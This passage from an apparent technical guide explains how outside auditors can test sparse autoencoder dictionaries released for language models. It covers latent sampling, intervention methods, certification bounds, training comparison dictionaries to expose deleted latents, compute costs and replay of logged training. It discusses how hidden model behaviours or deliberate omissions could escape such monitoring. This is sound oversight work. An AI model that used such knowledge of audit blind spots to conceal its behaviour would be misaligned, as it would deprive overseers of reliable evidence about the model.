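In published evaluations of labels, Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents from each SAE, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200, and SAEBench draws 1,000. Samples of these sizes are large enough to estimate an average but too small to rule out a rare fault. If an auditor draws 299 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 and finds no faults, about 650 latents could still be faulty.

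If only one of the 65,536 latents is bad, a random sample of 299 has a 0.46% chance of catching it, and the auditor would have to test about 62,260 to have a 95% chance. Sampling therefore offers almost no protection against a maker who has tampered with one or two latents. It also can't detect a missing latent, because the auditor can draw only from the latents in the release. The latents that an audit's conclusions depend on need individual testing, whether or not the sample includes them.

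The formula also assumes that the test detects every faulty latent in the sample. If it detects only half of them, $p$ has to be halved, and catching a fault that affects 1% of latents takes 598 draws instead of 299.

For each latent, the auditor should test the label and the latent's effect on the model separately. A good way to test the label is to write new text that fits it and see whether the latent fires. Tian and colleagues had a language model write such text from example passages alone. When they also gave it an automatically generated label, the new text was less likely to make the latent fire, apparently because some labels were too general. An auditor could try both methods. If text based on the passages makes the latent fire and text based on the label doesn't, the problem is in the label.

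Because this test leaves out latents with too few examples, an auditor of the million-latent Gemma Scope SAE would have to draw about 1,450 latents to get 299 results. Those results would describe only the more common latents, and the report should give the number of latents the auditor couldn't test.

To test a latent's effect, the auditor switches it off in passages where it fires, amplifies it in others, and records which predictions change most. Repeating this on another latent of similar strength shows how much change to expect from any disturbance. Many latents will have small effects or effects that don't match their labels, so the auditor should decide beforehand what counts as a fault. Label faults may be so common that the first few latents sampled include one, in which case the sample is more useful for estimating the fault rate than for finding out whether faults exist. If about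 half of 299 sampled latents fail, the true rate is probably between 44% and 56%.

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should wait until after downloading the suite to randomly select which latents to check, so that nobody could have known the selection in advance.

### Step 6: Keep the reconstruction out of the running model

An auditor can attach an SAE to a model in two ways. The first is to copy each activation into the SAE and record which latents fire, while the model continues with the original activation. The second is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, as in the delta loss test. An audit should use the first, because replacing the activation changes the model under examination.

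Replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions can change its output a lot. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did this at eight layers of Llama 3 8B, one layer at a time. In the best case, at layer 30, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's 67% of the time. At layer 4 it matched less than 1% of the time. On HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 63% to 58% with the SAE at layer 30 and to 27%, close to guessing, with the SAE at layer 4. These figures overstate the damage from normal use, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 latents per token instead of the 192 the SAEs were designed to keep.

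Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction is particularly risky for null findings. If the dictionary has no latent for some hidden behaviour, the reconstruction may lose much of the signal for it. The model might then stop misbehaving while the SAE is in place, and the auditor would find no sign of the behaviour in the latents or the output.

Interventions have to change the activation, but they can leave the rest of it alone. To move latent $i$ from strength $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the auditor computes

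$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

This is the same as changing the latent inside the SAE and then adding back the original reconstruction error. In the toy example, switching off latent 2 turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 0.16, −0.12). Using the reconstruction alone would give (2, 0, 0), which also deletes the part the dictionary missed. Karvonen and colleagues add the error back in most of their tests that edit latents, but not in RAVEL, where doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02.

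The autoencoder's reconstruction error can contain part of the concept that the auditor is trying to remove. If switching off a latent doesn't change the model's behaviour, the latent may be irrelevant, or the error may still carry enough of the concept to produce the behaviour. The auditor should record the size of the error on each token. An unusually large error just before a suspicious action is worth investigating even if no latent with a relevant label fired.

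### What the certification framework guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's main contribution is a mathematical certificate for SAEs. It sets an upper limit on a model's average prediction loss, using measurements of the same model with the SAE's reconstruction in place. They first run the SAE on one batch of text and list every latent that fires. Then they take a separate batch of test passages and compute

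$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{margin}.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on all text of that kind. $\hat{R}(h)$ is the measured loss with the reconstruction in place, using only the listed latents. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average size of the change in loss from the SAE's reconstruction, and $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test passages that need an unlisted latent. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The margin allows for the limited number of passages.

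At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 passages, the sum is 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919 bits per token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing at random over the whole vocabulary. This threshold is very lenient, since the model's own measured loss was about 5.3 bits. Even so, the SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 did not meet it, and more test text would not have changed that. The certificates also failed on sequences of random tokens, but not when only 15% of the tokens were random.

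The guarantee holds with 95% confidence under two main assumptions. The test passages must be independent random samples of the text the certificate is meant to cover, and the model and SAE must be fixed before anyone draws those passages. Capping the loss keeps $\Delta$ finite.

An auditor can satisfy the second assumption without trusting the maker by downloading the suite and then collecting new text. The assumption fails if the maker supplies the test text or could have trained the SAE on it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used C4, a public collection of web pages, which a dishonest maker could easily have included in the training data. The first assumption is harder to satisfy when the audited model is an agent. Their test passages were only 32 tokens long, but each step in an agent's transcript depends on the steps before it. The auditor would therefore have to treat each whole transcript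 as one independent sample, and would need thousands of them. The check also wouldn't test any trigger that never appears in the sampled text.

Even when both assumptions hold, the certificate limits only prediction loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it doesn't cover what latents mean or what they cause. Suppose a maker removes the latent for a concept that appears in one passage in 10,000. The loss on that passage can rise by at most 17 bits, which adds at most 0.0017 bits to the average. $\hat{\epsilon}$ can also rise by the same amount, so the certificate could go from 7.919 to about 7.922 bits, and the suite would still pass.

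## Training a second dictionary and comparing it with the first

The tests described so far can expose a missing latent only if the auditor already suspects which concept is missing. Training a second dictionary on the same model can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. But two dictionaries trained on the same site differ a lot even when both makers are honest, so an auditor has to know how much difference to expect before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

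### Choosing a site and finding text

The second dictionary should read the same site in the same version of the model as the released one. It should also have a similar width, L0 and activation rule, because these all affect which latents appear. Developers usually publish most of the settings. McDougall and colleagues give the learning rate, the batch size (4,096 activations) and the form of their two penalties, one that pulls L0 towards a target and one that discourages latents from firing too often. *Qwen-Scope* is less complete. It mentions a filter for activations with extremely large norms but gives no cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try several, from 5 to 20 times the median norm.

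Because Google and Alibaba keep their training text secret, the auditor needs a substitute. Most researchers use public web text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and a small Pythia model on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used about 50 million tokens of the Pile to train SAEs for a layer of Gemma 2 2B that Gemma Scope also covers. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a sample of the training text of SmolLM2, an unrelated small model, for two Qwen3 models.

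An auditor can also have the audited model write the training text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs trained on model-generated text agreed better across random seeds.

The best substitute for the developer's training text depends on the purpose. To look for a concept that the released suite might lack, the auditor should include plenty of text containing it, such as agent transcripts with faked test results. To judge whether the released dictionary is unusual, the auditor should match the developer's text as closely as possible, or differences between the dictionaries will mostly reflect differences in the text. Because the two purposes call for different text, one dictionary can't serve both well.

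Outsiders can approximately repeat one stage of Gemma Scope 2, the further training that turned each base SAE into a chat SAE. An auditor can download the base SAE, generate new replies to the public prompts DeepMind used, repeat the training and compare the result with the released chat SAE. If the released chat SAE lacks a latent that the base SAE and the auditor's version both have, that latent was lost or removed between the two releases. The comparison can't reveal a gap that was already in the base SAE, because both chat versions would inherit it.

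### Recording activations and training

The auditor needs to run the model on the text only as far as the chosen layer, and collects the activations there. At two bytes per number, 500 million activations of 4,096 numbers each take up about 4 terabytes, but an auditor who trains only one SAE doesn't have to store them all. Ghosh and colleagues kept a buffer of activations in memory, drew training batches from it and refilled it from new text.

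They also measured how much data an SAE needs. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Matching the reference's individual latents took much more data. In SAEs with 16,000 latents and a TopK-style rule, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Most latents in a second dictionary trained on this little text will therefore fail to match the released one's because of the short training alone, even if the dictionary reconstructs activations well.

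An outside auditor may get lower shares than these. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. An auditor normally doesn't have the developer's starting weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting the most varied activations rather than a random sample. This raised label scores in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs reconstructed activations less well because the selected activations tended to have large norms. A random sample is the safer choice for comparison with a released dictionary.

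### Matching latents across dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary is usually unrelated to latent 500 in another. The auditor finds counterparts by comparing the directions that latents write. Suppose a second dictionary for the toy example in the first section has a latent that writes (0, 0.8, 0.6). Latent 2 of the original dictionary writes (0, 0.6, 0.8). The new latent's cosine similarity is 0.96 with latent 2 and at most 0.64 with any other original latent, so under the usual threshold of 0.7 it matches only latent 2.

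In a real model, a similarity of 0.7 almost never happens by chance. For a given direction in 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 65,536 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.07.

The simplest method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so two latents can share a counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs latents one to one to maximise total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matches with both methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose use a stricter standard, counting a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both give it the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues used this standard to calculate the shares above.

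Matches below the threshold can be meaningless. In one pair from the study by Ghosh and colleagues, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent in the small-data SAE responded to medical topics, while its match responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

When a latent in the second dictionary has no match in the released SAE, the released SAE may still represent the same concept. It may have split the concept among several narrower latents, none of them similar enough to count as a match. Before reporting a gap, the auditor should run the released SAE on passages where the unmatched latent fires and check whether any small group of the SAE's latents picks out the same passages.

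### Why two honest runs differ

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the loss stops falling. Many different dictionaries have almost equally low loss, and the starting weights affect which one a run reaches. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grows, but only if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The evidence on splitting and absorption suggests that real SAEs have no single best dictionary.

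The 30% overlap mentioned earlier was between two 131K dictionaries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two 32,000-latent SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A single dictionary therefore probably lacks some meaningful latents that another run would find.

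Gerasimov and colleagues measured the variation more precisely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. All of them had 16,384 latents and saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. For latent $i$ of one SAE, the reappearance rate is the share of the other $N$ SAEs that contain a close match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

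Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes, $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction that latent $j$ writes in the $k$-th other SAE, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has a rate of 0.8.

The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The mean isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match and used a much larger dictionary on a different kind of site. An auditor should expect less agreement with a released suite than these 96 SAEs had with each other, because the developer and the auditor won't have trained on the same text in the same order.

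Longer training reduces the share of unstable latents (those with a rate of 5% or less) only up to a point. The share levelled off at about 8% as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. It also varies with the activation rule and the model. On GPT-2, 3% to 5% of latents were unstable with JumpReLU, the rule in the Gemma suites, compared with 5% to 12% with TopK, which the Qwen team used. Only about 1% were unstable in a TopK dictionary of the same size at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

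Most of what the GPT-2 dictionaries captured was in the stable latents. Removing a set of them damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. A typical example was a latent for words starting with "Tor". These results are reassuring for an auditor who cares about broad concepts, but unstable latents also fired less than half as often on average. A latent for a rare hidden behaviour might be unstable because it fires rarely, and removing it would barely change an average measure of damage.

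Individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical latent for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided up in many equally good ways. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model. Where it does, the concept is still present in the released dictionary, but the auditor may need several latents to detect it.

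Auditors can also use the reappearance rate to detect SAEs trained on a network with random weights, which they often can't detect from label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable.

### A test for missing latents

Even a dictionary trained in good faith has gaps, so an auditor needs to know whether the released one has more than would be expected. The following test illustrates one way to find out, but it is not an established audit procedure.

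Suppose the auditor trains $K$ dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, and adds the released one to make $K+1$. Latents that match each other across dictionaries count as one concept. For each dictionary $A$, the gap count is

$$g_A = \text{number of concepts found in all } K \text{ other dictionaries but not in } A.$$

If the maker trained the released dictionary in the same way as the auditor trained the others, only chance distinguishes it from them. It is then no more likely than any other to have the highest gap count, so ignoring ties,

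$$P(\text{released dictionary has the highest count}) = \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

With 19 dictionaries of the auditor's own, an honest release would come top 5% of the time.

To see what the test could detect, suppose there are 10,000 concepts, each of which gets a latent in 99% of untampered training runs. For each concept, the chance that a given dictionary lacks it while the other 19 all have it is $0.01 \times 0.99^{19}$, or 0.83%. An unaltered dictionary would therefore have about 83 gaps, give or take 9. If the maker deleted 50 of these latents, the count would rise to about 124, clearly more than chance would explain. Deleting five would raise it to only about 87, which is indistinguishable from chance.

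The list of gaps is more useful than the count in that case. An auditor can read example passages for 87 latents in an afternoon. If several concern favouring the developer's products, that would be worth pursuing, though a few of the 87 may look suspicious even if no gap was deliberate. The evidence is stronger if the auditor names the concept before reading the list. If a concept is missing by chance from exactly one of 20 comparable dictionaries, the probability that it is missing from the released one is 1 in 20.

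The test's weak point is its assumption that the developer and the auditor trained their dictionaries in the same way. If the auditor used FineWeb, all 19 of the auditor's dictionaries may contain latents for cookie notices and shopping pages that were rare in the developer's text. The released dictionary would then have the most gaps almost every time, whether or not the developer was honest. Differences in the number of training tokens, the width or the activation rule have the same effect. The auditor can reduce the problem by ignoring gaps that involve subjects common in the substitute text, or by training some dictionaries on a second collection and keeping only the gaps that appear with both. But the 5% figure no longer holds after such adjustments, so a high count is then a reason to investigate rather than a statistical result.

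For four layers, Gemma Scope 2 includes copies trained with extra seeds, which help the auditor separate chance from differences in method. The auditor can measure how well DeepMind's copies match each other and how well they match the auditor's dictionaries. If 70% of latents match among DeepMind's copies but only 45% match the auditor's, the 25-point difference comes from the training text or method rather than the seed. The auditor can't detect a deliberate omission from these copies alone, since DeepMind could have left the same latent out of all of them.

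Auditors can't use the first Gemma Scope to compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in that collection from the same seed.

The test would also fail to detect a developer who trained several dictionaries honestly and published the most convenient one, since that dictionary would have an ordinary number of gaps.

An auditor who is more interested in the model than in the developer's honesty can search all the dictionaries together instead of comparing them. If a concept gets a latent in 30% of training runs, at least one of five dictionaries will contain it 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). Searching more dictionaries also makes a null finding more informative. In the earlier calculation, finding nothing with a suite that had a 40% chance of revealing a behaviour lowered the behaviour's probability from 10% to 6.3%.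 Also finding nothing with a second dictionary that had the same chance and unrelated gaps would lower it to 3.8%. The actual gain would be smaller, because some gaps come from weaknesses that all SAEs share, such as absorption.

### What a second dictionary costs

The cost has two parts, running the model to get activations and training the SAE on them. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Reaching the middle layer uses about half of the model's $N$ weights, so it takes about $N$ operations. An SAE with $M$ latents on activations of $n$ numbers has about $2nM$ weights, and training takes about six operations per weight, or $12nM$ in total. For $T$ tokens, the cost is

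$$C \approx T\,(N + 12\,nM).$$

Training an SAE with 65,536 latents on an 8-billion-parameter model's activations over 500 million tokens, with 4,096 numbers per activation, takes about $5.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Running the model takes $4.0 \times 10^{18}$ of these, and training the SAE takes $1.6 \times 10^{18}$. A data-centre accelerator that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in roughly four hours, which would cost about $12 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

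The table applies the same arithmetic to larger jobs. The last row uses DeepMind's statement that the first Gemma Scope took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3's training took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

| Job | Operations | Time on one accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE at a middle layer | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 hours |
| 19 SAEs at that layer, for the comparison test | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 day |
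| One SAE for the residual stream at each of 32 layers | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 days |
| The whole of the first Gemma Scope | over 6 × 10²² | 5 years |

Additional SAEs at the same site take relatively little compute to train because they can reuse the activations. Nineteen SAEs wouldn't fit in one accelerator's memory at once, so the auditor would probably store the 4 terabytes of activations and train a few SAEs at a time.

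These ideal times leave out failed runs, experiments with settings and time spent waiting for data. They are also based on training with 500 million tokens, whereas DeepMind used 8 billion for most SAEs in its first suite. Matching that would take 16 times as long, or about two and a half days for the single SAE. Most auditors could not train a full suite. Google DeepMind (2025) trained over a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, compared with about half a billion for the single SAE.

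### What outsiders have trained

Existing projects show that the scale of the estimate is realistic. The closest to the worked example is *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a set of SAEs with 65,536 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens. It covers two late layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Half of the text came from SlimPajama, and the other half consisted of safety-related prompts from BeaverTails with replies written by the model under study. The activations came in equal parts from the base and chat models, so one dictionary serves both. For Qwen3.5-9B, this gives auditors a dictionary trained partly on the chat version's activations, which Alibaba's suite doesn't provide.

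Consumer hardware is enough to train a smaller dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, Kroonen AI (2026) trained 16,384 latents at one layer on about 50 million tokens from the Pile. The job took about four hours on a gaming graphics card, with more than half of that spent collecting activations. By the formula above, a data-centre accelerator would do the same job in about 20 minutes.

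Kroonen AI also fine-tuned a copy of the model to have a personality, trained an SAE on it, and attributed the latents that appeared only in that SAE to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may well explain some of them, especially those that correlate with the personality. But two SAEs trained for 50 million tokens on the same unmodified model would also have many unmatched latents. Training a second SAE on the unmodified model with a different seed would show how many to expect without fine-tuning.

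Outsiders can also cover every layer if they limit the subject of the training text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the 64 layers of a Qwen model newer than any in Alibaba's suite. Each SAE has 40,960 latents and was trained on 110 million tokens of coding text, some of it written by the model itself. By the same arithmetic, training the suite would take about 16 hours on one accelerator. Its maker built it to speed up text generation, not for audits, and an SAE trained only on code is a poor tool for finding out how the model treats people. The suite could still be a good starting point for someone who uses the model as a coding agent.

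A second dictionary is not always independent of the first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models, trained on public educational web pages with 14 data-centre graphics processors. The SAEs cover every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models at three sites, but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. They improve on most of *Qwen-Scope* by using public text and activations from chat models. However, every author lists Alibaba as an affiliation, so an auditor worried about Alibaba's interests gains less from comparing the two suites than the different training text would suggest.

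### Models whose weights are private

An auditor can't train an SAE through a chat window or an ordinary API, because these return text and the SAE needs activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see inside models and know how developers built them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe several levels of access. With grey-box access, the developer shares some internal values, such as activations. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights.

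A developer concedes less by sharing activations for training an SAE than by giving the auditor access to the model. The auditor supplies text, and the developer runs the model on it and returns the activations from one layer. If each activation had 16,384 numbers, 500 million activations would take up about 16 terabytes. The auditor could then train a dictionary and read its latents, but would have to ask the developer again to amplify or suppress a latent or to try a new prompt. It would also be hard to verify that the activations came from the model that customers use.

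Running the auditor's code on the developer's computers solves most of these problems. The auditor can train the SAE as the model runs, without moving the activations, and can test latents by intervening on them. The developer has to provide a secure environment, enough computing time and a rule about what the auditor may take away. The rule should let the auditor take at least the trained SAE or a list of its latents, since otherwise nobody else can check the comparison. Developers may hesitate to release the SAE because it reveals something about how a private model works.

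In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought evaluation on the developer's premises was the best arrangement but unfeasible. Developers have since given outsiders much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited written reasoning. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it is text, and training an SAE requires activations.

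Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, the four embedded assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Either arrangement could allow an assessor to train a second dictionary, depending on whether the assessor's permissions include recording activations or running training code. An assessor who plans to report a null finding should settle this before the work starts. Redactions could also matter more than usual, because removing a few latents from the published list could hide the gap that the comparison found.

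### Replaying part of a logged training run

If a developer won't let an auditor train a dictionary, or the auditor can't get suitable text, the auditor could instead check how the developer trained its own. During training, the developer saves the SAE's weights and the state of the training program at regular intervals and records which text it used in between. It publishes hashes of these records before the auditor picks random intervals to check. For each interval, the auditor repeats the training from one saved point to the next and compares the result with what the developer saved.

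A run of 500 million tokens in batches of 4,096 has about 122,000 steps. If the developer saves the state 100 times, each interval has about 1,220 steps, and replaying ten intervals takes a tenth of the original compute. If the developer departed from its records in 20 of the 100 intervals, ten random replays have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20, but the chance is only 10% if it did so in a single interval. The auditor should also check that the final saved weights are identical to the published ones, apart from any documented rescaling. This check would expose a latent that the developer deleted after training.

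The two results won't match exactly, because parallel processors add numbers in different orders and the resulting rounding differences grow as training continues. Short intervals limit this growth, but the auditor still has to allow some tolerance, and a developer could make changes small enough to stay within it.

A successful replay is good evidence that the published dictionary came from the recorded text and settings, but not that the text was suitable. A developer that had filtered out every agent transcript beforehand would still pass, because its records would accurately show the filtered text. The auditor therefore needs permission to search the text as well as replay the training, perhaps only on the developer's premises. Searching for a named concept would show whether the released SAE was trained on any examples of it, which a second dictionary can't show.

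Replay also can't show that a developer trained ten dictionaries, logged all of them honestly and published the most convenient one. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the random seed after the developer has fixed the text and settings, so that only one run counts as official. Both sides would have to agree to this before training begins. For already public suites, replay is possible only if the developer kept detailed enough records.
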